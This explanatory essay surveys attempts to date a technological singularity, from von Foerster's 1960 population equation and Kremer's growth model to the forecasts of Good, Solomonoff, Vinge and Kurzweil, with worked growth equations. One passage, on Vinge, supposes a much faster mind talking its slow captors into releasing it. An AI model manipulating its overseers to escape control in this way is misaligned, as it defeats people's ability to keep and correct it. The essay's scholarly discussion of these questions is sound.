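# Forecasting the date of a technological singularity: when machines replace human ingenuity as the driver of economic change

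## What it means to date a singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines replace human minds as the main source of technological and economic progress. Since 1960, mathematicians, computer scientists, novelists and economists have tried to predict when it will happen. A singularity date is only as clear as the event it refers to, and forecasters have had quite different events in mind.

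Most forecasts start from the same view of history. Before the singularity, people have the ideas and machines carry them out. Better machines may help people test ideas faster, but the supply of human ingenuity still limits how fast the economy changes. At some date, machines begin to produce the ideas, including those for better machines, and the number and ability of people no longer limit the pace of change.

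The term comes from Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, a memorial essay for a friend and mathematician who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about accelerating technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". The sentence before that remark describes von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science. Ulam was summarizing the conversation, not quoting it, and he gave no date and mentioned no thinking machine. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who did most to spread the term, remarked in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the idea.

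### One word, several events

Vinge used "singularity" to mean the creation, through technology, of minds greater than human ones, which he expected between 2005 and 2030. He called it "a point where our models must be discarded", because people cannot foresee what a cleverer mind will do. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist, illustrated the argument with chess, noting that to know where the computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play at its level. A singularity date in this sense is the date on which the first such mind is created. Vinge thought it could come from a computer program, but also from computer networks that "wake up", close links between brains and computers, or biological improvement of the human intellect.

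In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described what might happen once a machine is better than any person at intellectual work. It would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a superior successor, which could do the same. Good called this an intelligence explosion. The phrase now means AI systems improving AI so fast that years of progress take months or less. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first such machine. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute that it is unquestionable and distinguish outcomes that Good treated as one. AI might match the work of human researchers at equal cost without AI progress speeding up, because ideas may get harder to find or some other input may run short. If progress does speed up with no extra human labour or computing power, they call it self-sustaining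 acceleration. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the stricter case in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

Economists tend to date the singularity by a jump in growth. Explosive growth usually means world output growing about ten times as fast as now, at 20 to 30 percent a year or more. That would be a sharp break with the past, since *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) puts US growth at roughly 2 percent a year for the past 150 years. The writer Calum Chace focuses more on work than on output. *The economic singularity discussion paper and questions* uses his term "Economic Singularity" to mean the arrival of an economy with no jobs for the great majority of people.

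Finally, some singularity dates come from equations in which population, output or technology rises to infinity at a finite date, called a finite-time singularity. The date is a property of the equation and doesn't establish that anything will happen in the world on that day. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature and noted that few people, if any, think literally infinite progress is plausible. He also complained that the mathematical sense had led critics to dismiss all the others as unphysical.

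These events are distinct, and Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong versions of the popular accounts contradict each other. Someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that the new minds will not change the trend. Good's argument implies that they would, while Vinge's implies that nobody can know whether they would.

So one person can hold several singularity dates that are far apart. Jones, for example, accepts that AI capabilities have grown very rapidly and will continue to, but expects them to add only modestly to economic growth over the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). A reader who agrees with him could consistently expect an intelligence explosion in the next few years and explosive growth in the 2040s or later.

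The same ambiguity runs through the announcements of 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of "standing in the foothills of the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). In October the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) explains that he means AI drastically speeding up science and technology until people struggle to keep up. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagrees with all of these claims except Hassabis's. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he doubts that later generations will pick out any single moment, and is confident that if they do, it will not fall in this decade. The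 dispute is partly about how capable AI is and partly about what "singularity" means. Clark's could begin in a year when output grows by 2 percent, while Chace's could not begin while most people still have jobs.

### What the picture takes for granted

The pre-singularity picture rests on five assumptions, and a forecast can fail on any one of them.

This definition of a singularity treats ideas as the scarce input, so that more ideas mean more progress. That is not obviously true, even in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues list computing power for experiments, computing power for training and good data among the things that could limit a laboratory's progress, however clever its researchers. In the wider economy, Jones expects "weak links", tasks that other tasks cannot easily replace, to slow any acceleration. Growth might also take off without a faster flow of ideas. In *Economic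 Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) single out the case in which machines take over production but not research, and so can make copies of themselves, which ends the scarcity of workers.

It also assumes that human minds supply the ideas. Yudkowsky, describing Vinge's position, says that human brains produced all social and technological progress so far. Vinge compared people with animals, which adapt little faster than natural selection allows, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads. The assumption is hard to fault for most of the last few thousand years, but harder to defend for recent decades. Vinge thought in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test, and he took such partnerships seriously as a route to the singularity. In AI research, machine contributions go back a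 decade. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, cites AI that found better methods for training neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. When people and programs reach results together, the date on which machines supply "most" ideas depends on how one divides the credit.

Machines must then be able to substitute for those minds. Vinge took seriously the chance that they would not. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers supposed, he wrote, the hardware of the day might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Progress in chips might then level off because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. He thought people would look back on the result as a golden age, and as the end of progress. In 2026, as Clark told his audience, AI systems supplied core insights for solutions to long-standing mathematical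 problems, so the claim that machines cannot have important ideas is no longer tenable. It is still unclear whether they can do every part of research. Cunningham and colleagues note that if AI agents can do some parts but lack, say, the taste to choose a good problem, human labour remains the bottleneck.

A single date also requires the crossing to happen at or near a single moment. In 1993 Vinge wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards. His notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) also describe a "soft takeoff" that lasts years and whose exact beginning and end people might dispute. An apparent jump is also weak evidence of a real one. Sandberg turns an observation of Yudkowsky's into a small model in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises linearly, as a + bt, where t is time. People barely notice differences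 among minds far below their own, so the machine's steady progress looks like a long stall followed by a sudden jump through the narrow human range and beyond it.

Last, the change has to be visible in data, or nobody can check the date. The symptoms Vinge offered included automation taking over higher and higher-level jobs and radical ideas becoming commonplace faster. He reckoned that the time an idea took to spread had fallen from decades to about eighteen months, but admitted that this impression might only reflect his imagination fading with age. Economic statistics are firmer but may measure the wrong thing. Jones observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet people are not 100 million times more productive. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts are the best known, defined the singularity as change so rapid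 that it transforms human life irreversibly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* says that in *The Singularity Is Near* he was reluctant to translate this into a figure for economic growth.

### Why ideas, and an equation for them

Ideas get this special place because everyone can use the same idea at once. Two farmers need two tractors to plough at the same time, but every factory in the world can build tractors from one design, and the design does not wear out. A country with twice as many farmers therefore needs twice as many tractors to be equally well off, but not twice as many designs. This means income per person can keep rising as long as the total stock of ideas does, so the forecaster has to work out what makes that stock grow.

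The usual answer is an idea production function, an equation giving the rate of new ideas from research effort and from the ideas already found. The version that most recent work on AI uses goes back to a 1995 paper by Jones:

dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, the accumulated stock of ideas measured by what it makes possible. In AI research A often stands for the efficiency of algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple yardstick for this: the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model of 2019, shrank by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the amount by which A increases per unit of time. L is research effort, traditionally the number of researchers. (Ord also writes a constant in front for the productivity of each researcher; choosing suitable units removes it.)

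The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how much extra effort helps. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas per year. With λ = 0.75, they produce only about 1.7 times as many, because they duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 1, a fixed team adds the same amount to A every year, so by the time A has doubled, its growth rate has halved.

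Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, L^λ A^(−β). If L stays fixed and β is above zero, that rate falls as A rises. To keep it steady, research effort must keep growing, and the steady rate is λ/β times the growth rate of L. If λ = 1 and β = 2, a research workforce that grows by 4 percent a year sustains technological growth of 2 percent a year. Before a singularity, then, progress continues only as fast as society can find more human researchers. Clark made a similar point to the IMF when he said that most countries have spent half a century hiring more researchers while research productivity fell.

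Now let machines do the research. Ord shows the step that several recent models take: the amount of AI labour equals computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it, A. Putting L = CA into the equation gives

dA/dt = C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Technology now raises the research effort that produces technology. If λ is larger than β, the exponent on A exceeds 1 and growth speeds up even with computing power fixed. Ord cautions that A here measures how efficiently AI does research at a given level of ability, so the equation describes an explosion of labour, and an explosion of intelligence would need a further model.

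### How an exponent turns into a date

When the exponent on A is exactly 1, the equation is dA/dt = cA and growth is exponential. The level rises by the same percentage every year, c, and never reaches infinity at any finite date. Raise the exponent slightly above 1 and the behaviour changes in kind:

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε)

The growth rate is now cA^ε, which rises with the level reached. This is hyperbolic growth. To find when it reaches infinity, ask how long each small gain in A takes, which is the gain divided by cA^(1+ε), and add up those times from the starting level A0 all the way to infinity. Because each later gain takes so much less time than the last, the sum is finite:

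T* = 1/(ε c A0^ε)

Take a starting level of 1 and initial growth of 3 percent a year, so that c = 0.03. With ε = 1, T* is 1/0.03, or about 33 years. With ε = 0.5 it is about 67 years. With ε = 0.1 it is 333. Steady exponential growth at 3 percent has only multiplied the level by about 2.7 after 33 years, and has no T* at all. The paths look like this:

| Years from the start | Exponential | Hyperbolic, ε = 0.5 | Hyperbolic, ε = 1 |
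|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 2.04 | 2.50 |
| 30 | 2.46 | 3.31 | 10 |
| 33 | 2.69 | 3.92 | 100 |
| 60 | 6.05 | 100 | past T* |

The top row shows why the date is hard to forecast. After ten years the three levels lie within about 6 percent of each other, well inside the error of most historical estimates of world output, yet they imply a singularity in 23 more years, in 57 more years, or never. Lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.5 delays the date by a generation. Lowering the starting growth rate from 3 percent to 2 also moves the ε = 1 date from 33 years to 50.

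Ord doubts that anybody in the field believes the curve will actually reach infinity. Its users expect some limit to take over before T*, much as exponential growth in nature usually turns out to be the lower part of an S-shaped curve. T* can still be informative. With ε = 1, the level passes 100 in year 33.0 and 1,000 about four months later, so the exact point where the formula breaks down has little effect on the date. It matters more for smaller exponents. With ε = 0.5, the level passes 100 seven years before T*.

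Sandberg describes growth theorists who would rule out such equations by requiring that knowledge never become infinite at a finite date and never start from nothing at a finite date in the past. Among simple power laws, only ε = 0, exact exponential growth, meets both requirements. Sandberg replies that this is too strict, since a highly simplified model can be right about a few decades without holding for all of time. This seems correct, but for the same reason, a good fit over some past centuries does not guarantee that the curve will hold for the decades being forecast.

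Faster-than-exponential growth does not always imply a singularity date. In Ord's example, dA/dt = A log(A), the growth rate keeps rising, but too slowly for A to become infinite in finite time. Kurzweil preferred an equation of this form because he could not see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Such an equation does not give a date by itself, so anyone who uses it has to choose a level of technology to count as the singularity.

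## Von Foerster's population equation and 13 November 2026

The oldest singularity date in this literature is a prediction of when world population would reach infinity. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published it in *Science* in November 1960. *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* gives machines no part in its argument. People supply all the ingenuity until then, so the paper shows where growth driven by human ingenuity leads if nothing interrupts it.

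Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth rate falls as they multiply, and the population levels off. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that creatures able to communicate might instead grow faster as their numbers rise. People form coalitions, and a large enough coalition acts almost like a single player in a game against nature. The more members it has, the better it may overcome hazards and improve living conditions. The mathematician Hart (2026) makes the same point in *News just in* by comparing bacteria, which double at a steady pace in ideal conditions, with people, who have the advantage of being able to think.

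The three authors therefore let the growth rate rise with population, N:

(1/N) dN/dt = a N^(1/k)

This is the hyperbolic equation dA/dt = cA^(1+ε) with population in place of technology and 1/k in place of ε. Its solution is N = K/τ^k, where τ is the number of years left until the singularity. The authors gathered 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the constants that fitted them best. They got

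N = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99

with τ counted back from the year 2026.87. The estimates typically lie about 7 percent from the curve.

Because k is so close to 1, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population, and population doubles every time the years left halve. In 1960, with 67 years to go, the next doubling would take about 34 years and the one after that about 17. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives slightly shorter doubling times, 30 years in 1960 and five by 2016. Those figures match the doubling time printed in the 1960 paper, 0.445 times the years left, but the paper's equations give 0.50 times the years left.

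The margin of error on the date was 5.5 years either way, so the fit pointed to some time between 2021 and 2032. The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. (The joke cost no accuracy, since 2026.87 does fall in the middle of November.)

### How much a good fit could establish

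Von Foerster and his coauthors claimed that earlier rulers, given the equation and the population evidence of their own times, could also have predicted the date: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own margin at about ten years.

Most of the forecast's apparent improvement over eleven centuries came from the date getting closer. The error would have been about a quarter of the time remaining for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and was about a seventh for Napoleon and for von Foerster and his colleagues. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a model of AI research in which improvements arrive at random. In that model, even an observer who knows every parameter remains just as uncertain, relative to the time left, as the singularity approaches.

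Charlemagne also had no estimates of world population, which modern scholars produced. He had no reason to choose this equation, which the authors picked knowing how the population had grown over the next eleven centuries.

The older data also provide very little information about the date. Moving the singularity from 2027 to 2052 increases the time remaining by about 1 percent when counted from the time of Christ, 5 percent from 1500 and 20 percent from 1900. The predicted populations change by roughly the same proportions, and a small change in K can offset much of that. The population estimates are far more uncertain. For the year 1, those collected by the economist Kremer (1993) in *Population Growth and Technological Change* range from 133 million to 300 million. The date therefore depends mainly on data from the last few decades before 1960.

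Later fits support this. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* uses population and economic data to put the singularity at 2052, plus or minus 10 years, which does not overlap with the range published in 1960. *Hominid evolution* (2010) presents a hyperbola that diverges around 2040 and still agrees well with the data before 2000. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) concludes that the statistical error makes a reliable date almost impossible to estimate. This seems right, at least for a curve fitted to population alone.

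The fit showed that population growth had sped up for a very long time, roughly in step with population itself. It could not show why, and a forecaster needs to know why to judge when the pattern will stop. Von Foerster and his colleagues made fun of the danger of extrapolating by running the curve backwards. It put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, which they noted was far beyond any estimate of the age of the universe. They warned readers to expect such inconsistencies in the remote past, where the assumption that people communicate starts to lose its meaning.

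### More people, more ideas, more food

Kremer supplied the missing explanation. More people have more ideas, and more ideas feed more people. He started with output, Y, which depends on technology, A, and population, p, on a fixed amount of land:

Y = A p^α

The exponent α is less than 1 because each extra person on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is therefore A p^(α−1), which falls as people crowd in. Kremer then added the assumption of Thomas Malthus, the English economist who held that population expands to the limit of its food supply. Population grows when income is above some level ȳ and shrinks when income is below it, so it settles at

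p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

A small advance in technology can support many more people. If α is two-thirds, doubling A allows population to rise eightfold.

For the supply of ideas, Kremer assumed that everyone has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use the result. If g is research productivity per person, technology grows at the rate

(1/A) dA/dt = g p

Since population follows technology, combining the equations gives

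(1/p) dp/dt = [g/(1−α)] p

This is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1. It now follows from two claims about the world that others can test separately.

Kremer's research equation sets λ to 1 and β to 0 in the idea production function, so ideas never get harder to find. Charles Jones objected to this, and Kremer showed that under Jones's more general version, the growth rate of population is proportional to p raised to the power λ − (1−α)β. With α at two-thirds and both λ and β at 1, the power is two-thirds, and population still heads for infinity at a finite date. At that value of α, a farming population needs λ to exceed only a third of β for this to happen, because each advance in technology supports many more people who can produce ideas. Machines that do their own research on fixed computing power need λ to exceed β.

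To test the pattern, Kremer used population estimates going back a million years. Annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. It was below 0.001 percent before 10,000 BC, averaged 0.07 percent between AD 1 and 1600, and reached 2 percent in the 1960s. Population size accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates when every period counts equally, and 62 percent when longer periods count for more. The relationship weakens around the Black Death and the Mongol conquests, but it holds in three other sets of estimates.

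World history alone cannot show that larger populations made technology grow faster, because technology might have sped itself up, with population merely following. Kremer gave two reasons to doubt this. One is that for technology to produce the observed pattern by itself, its growth rate would have had to increase eightfold when its level doubled after the Second World War, and it did not.

His other reason comes from regions that had no contact with one another. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If people began with similar tools and at similar densities, the larger regions had more people and should have had more inventions.

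By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while the people of mainland Australia were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and the people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. The five regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area, and Kremer put the odds of that happening by chance at 1 in 120. Population density also fell with land area, from 4.85 people per square kilometre in the Old World to 0.36 in the Americas and 0.026 in Australia.

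The comparison covers only five regions, which differed in climate, crops and animals as well as in population. Kremer's equation also matches their ranking better than their actual population densities. When he adjusted it to fit the Old World, it predicted only about 0.06 people per square kilometre for the Americas, and the fit required a coefficient six times as large as the one from world population. Even so, the ranking is the paper's best evidence that more people meant faster progress, because it is hard to explain if technology advances at the same pace regardless of population.

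### How the loop broke

The model so far assumes that population adjusts instantly to technology, but in Kremer's fuller model it takes time. As technology speeds up, births can no longer keep pace, so income per person begins to rise. At low incomes, people with more money have more surviving children. At higher incomes they have fewer, a shift known as the demographic transition. The reasons include the rising value of people's time, especially women's, and longer education. In Kremer's account, the acceleration therefore ends because of the wealth it produces, and doesn't require famine or environmental collapse to stop it.

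The table compares the 1960 formula with what happened, using Kremer's population figures up to 1990.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula growth per year to next row | Actual growth per year to next row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 7.0% | 1.2% |
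| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | – | – |

The formula predicted the size of the world's population well for more than thirty years. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it began to falter only around 1993. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the date, the population was above the formula's prediction. But the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s and dropped below the formula's by the 1980s. Because the population had started out above the curve, the curve took until the mid-1990s to overtake it. Population totals alone would therefore have seemed to confirm the forecast for some two decades after the mechanism behind it had started to fail.

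Population would eventually have fallen below the formula's prediction even if families had stayed large. The formula requires growth of more than 4 percent a year from 2002 and about 14 percent by 2020, and people cannot reproduce that fast. The demographic transition made population fall below the prediction sooner, and it made the growth rate decline instead of rising more slowly.

The original fit was still reasonable. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) finds that the hyperbola best describes the first 290 years of the industrial era, followed by a reversal over the last six decades. For most of history, extra output supported more people, some of whom had new ideas. After the transition, it raised incomes instead, while the population was about the size it would have been anyway, or smaller. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic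 and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports that world output followed an even steeper curve than population until 1973. David Roodman later fitted his own curve to world output.

On 13 November 2026, the world had about 8.3 billion people, the figure DeGeurin (2026) had given a month earlier in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. The formula predicted about 2 trillion for that date. Public worry had long since shifted to falling birth rates. The average woman had about 5.3 children in 1963 and has about 2.2 now, according to James (2026) in *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children*. An analysis covered in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) suggests that fertility is probably already too low to keep the population steady in the long run.

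Cohen wrote in *Newsweek* that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, because in its last section the authors call for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population constant by cutting the average family to just above two children. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult and mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on larger families. In most countries, family size has fallen to about that level without central control.

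Von Foerster may never have expected the curve to hold. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* presented him as "the latest to cry extinction of the human race". But the complex-systems researcher Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, describes it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that a fixed model is hopeless when the system can regulate itself, combined with a serious plea to do something about population growth. The closing pages of von Foerster's paper support Rocha's account.

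### Could machines repair it?

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander drew a different lesson from the same history in his 2019 essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*. The essay treats the old acceleration as a real process that was heading toward a singularity until the demographic transition interrupted it. More technology still produced more wealth, but the wealth no longer produced more people to do research. AI could restore that link, because a richer society could build more AI researchers without waiting for people to be born and raised.

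The argument fits Kremer's equations well. The equations also imply that if nothing replaces the missing link, progress driven by human minds alone will slow down. Countries can keep adding researchers for a while by putting a larger share of their people into research, but a shrinking population eventually leaves fewer people to draw on. On this view, there will be no singularity to forecast unless machines can take over the research.

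But Alexander's argument gives a condition, and two thousand years of population estimates cannot establish when machines will meet it or how much research a given sum of money will buy once machines do the work. The old loop ran at the speed of human reproduction, with land as its fixed input. A loop through computers would have a different speed and different limits, so even an equation that fit past population perfectly would not give its date.

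## Forecasts from computing power: Good, Solomonoff, Vinge and Kurzweil

Computer hardware kept getting cheaper at a fairly steady pace, which gave forecasters a trend that did not depend on birth rates. By guessing how much computing a human brain does, they could estimate when a machine would match it. Ray Solomonoff, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil all used that comparison, and their dates run from 2005 to 2045. They built on an older argument that does not rely on a hardware trend.

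Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that a machine able to outdo people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an intelligence explosion. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought human survival depended on building one early.

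The argument contains no rates, so it does not show how fast the later improvements would come. Vinge (1993) quotes Good as thinking it "more probable than not" that the first machine would arrive within the twentieth century.

No ultraintelligent machine was built in the twentieth century. Good believed that designing one required a better understanding of the brain, or of thought, and he offered a theory of how groups of neurons might store meaning and memories. Researchers still lacked that understanding in 2000. The capable AI systems of the 2020s came mainly from training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, and their designers still had no complete theory of how people think.

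### Machines that speed up their own construction

Twenty years after Good, Solomonoff estimated the rates of progress that Good had left out. He had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name, as Grace Solomonoff (2026) recounts in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), he set out a series of milestones. The first was a general theory of problem solving, which he expected in 1 to 50 years, and more probably in 2 to 25. Five or ten years later, machines would be able to usefully improve themselves and read almost any English text. A few years after that, a machine would solve problems about as well as a person in fields such as mathematics and science.

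Copying that machine would be much cheaper than training it. Solomonoff thought that at most several thousand creative people were responsible for progress in computer science, so ten thousand copies would roughly match them. Building the copies might take ten years.

He then wrote two equations for what would happen next. Let c be the size of the research community, counting people and machines together, with the human community as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. Then

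dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = kc

The first equation says that the community grows by however many machine researchers the annual budget, R, can buy. The second says that computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers working on it. Solomonoff assumed that people alone halve the cost every four years, which makes k equal to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Once the machines are as numerous as the people, the cost halves every two years instead. Combining the equations gives

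dc/dt = k(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, the squared term dominates and growth becomes hyperbolic, with ε = 1. For any budget above zero, c goes to infinity at a finite date.

An R of 0.1 means that a year's budget, at the starting price, buys machines equal to a tenth of the human community. With that budget, the equation predicts that the community will double in 5.3 years, then again in 2.8, 1.4, 0.7 and 0.4 years. The doublings never end, but their times add up to only about 11 years. Changing the budget changes this total by a much smaller factor. Solomonoff found that ten times the budget shortens the wait to about 4.6 years, and a tenth of the budget lengthens it to about 21.5.

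To estimate a date, he guessed that hardware with the power of one brain cost $10 million in 1985. Hardware with the power of ten thousand brains would have cost $100 billion. Prices that halve every four years fall a thousandfold in 40 years, so the same hardware would cost $100 million in 2025. Anyone who then spent $10 million a year would have an R of 0.1 and would reach what he called the "infinity point" about 11 years later, in 2036.

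Solomonoff did not believe that growth would become infinite, as it does in his equation, but he expected the research community to grow by a factor of at least 100. In the equation, this happens about six weeks before growth becomes infinite. To convey what that would be like, he asked readers to imagine a century of inventions, from cars and aeroplanes to lasers and computers, arriving in a single year.

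The result depends mostly on the second equation, which assumes, like Kremer's model of population, that ideas never get harder to find, so doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate of progress. Solomonoff knew that costs had kept falling only because engineers had moved from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. For undiscovered technologies, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". Researchers who later modeled automated AI research dropped the assumption that ideas never get harder to find and examined whether the feedback loop still produces runaway growth.

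The date also depends on software, which the hardware calculation does not cover. Adding up his milestones, with the more probable range for the general theory, puts the ten thousand copies between about 2005 and the early 2030s. If they came late, cheap hardware would not be enough until they arrived. If they came on time, 2036 would probably be too late, since spending in the data-centre boom of 2026 is vastly more than $10 million a year.

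### Vinge's window, with four years left

Vinge wrote, in an essay without equations, that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making thirty-year predictions for thirty years.

Vinge's main evidence was the steady improvement of hardware. He described an August 1992 workshop where most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. That gives a range of 2002 to 2032, which is nearly Vinge's own window. But he also expected the software to be tricky and involve many false starts, so that thinking machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. If so, his window should have extended well past 2032, but he seems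 to have made no allowance for this delay.

Vinge was confident partly because he saw four routes to superhuman intelligence, and better hardware would help with all of them except the biological improvement of the human mind. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than building an artificial mind from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. His suggestions included letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. He also thought the internet might reach superhuman intelligence first. AI programs have since advanced much further than the other three routes.

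Vinge claimed that forecasting fails beyond the singularity because the minds there would think better than people, not merely faster. People can reason about a mind that is only faster. A prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly, for example, would probably find a way to talk them into releasing him, given years of his own time. But running a dog's mind at high speed for a thousand subjective years would probably not produce one human insight, and people would be in the dog's position relative to a better mind. Vinge said science-fiction writers had already run into "an opaque wall across the future", though they had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away.

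Kurzweil disagreed with Vinge. He compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, from beyond which no light escapes, and pointed out that physicists still draw conclusions about what is inside. The disagreement affects how far forecasters can extend a trend line. In Vinge's view, they can follow it up to the arrival of superhuman minds but should not trust it afterwards.

As of December 2026, Vinge's window has four years left, and close followers of the field disagree about whether the singularity will fall within it. Sam Altman says it has already begun. Marcus is confident that it will not happen this decade, which would make Vinge wrong. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) reports experts who answered Altman that AI cannot yet learn as it operates or make itself smarter. But the runaway Vinge forecast does not require a system to make itself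 smarter, because a laboratory can use one system to help build the next, and AI has been contributing to AI research since at least 2016.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, says that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on the kind of event Vinge wrote about, though he doubts that this is the right discussion to have. Vinge's 1993 forecast has held up respectably. The event has not clearly happened, but few people would now call it absurd to expect it by 2030.

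### How Kurzweil reaches 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil extended the hardware curve in both directions. For *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), he plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The points curved upwards on a chart where steady exponential growth would be a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

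Kurzweil explained that curve with his law of accelerating returns. Each stage of an evolutionary process creates better methods, which people or organisms then use to create the next stage, so progress is exponential. Success also attracts more resources, so the exponential rate rises too. He applied the law to everything from the first cells to computers, and concluded that progress in the twenty-first century would equal about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate.

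The appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), puts this into equations. W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V is computing power per dollar, which he takes to be proportional to W. If knowledge grows in proportion to V alone, then W grows exponentially. Kurzweil adds N, the resources that people devote to computing, which also grow exponentially:

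dW/dt = c₂NV

The growth rate of W is now proportional to N, so it also rises exponentially. He calls this double exponential growth. It has no finite-time singularity, so he had to pick a level of computing power instead.

Kurzweil started by estimating that a functional simulation of all the brain's regions would take 10^16 calculations per second. Simulating the important details of every neuron and connection would take 10^19 (10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections each × 10^2 transactions per second × 10^3 calculations per transaction). He used the lower figure. In a question-and-answer piece for his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by 2020, while the book's appendix gives 2023.

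He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and researchers already had working models of a couple of dozen brain regions. He thought they would have models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s and could add the brain's methods to existing AI techniques. He expected both the hardware and the software to be ready by the end of the 2020s, so he bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation.

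The 2045 date comes from adding up all the computing that the world buys. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation from the book:

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10^17 | 10^26 |
| World spending on computing per year | $10^12 | $10^12 |
| New computing power per year | 10^26 | 10^35 |
| Compared with all living human brains (10^26) | equal | a billion times as much |

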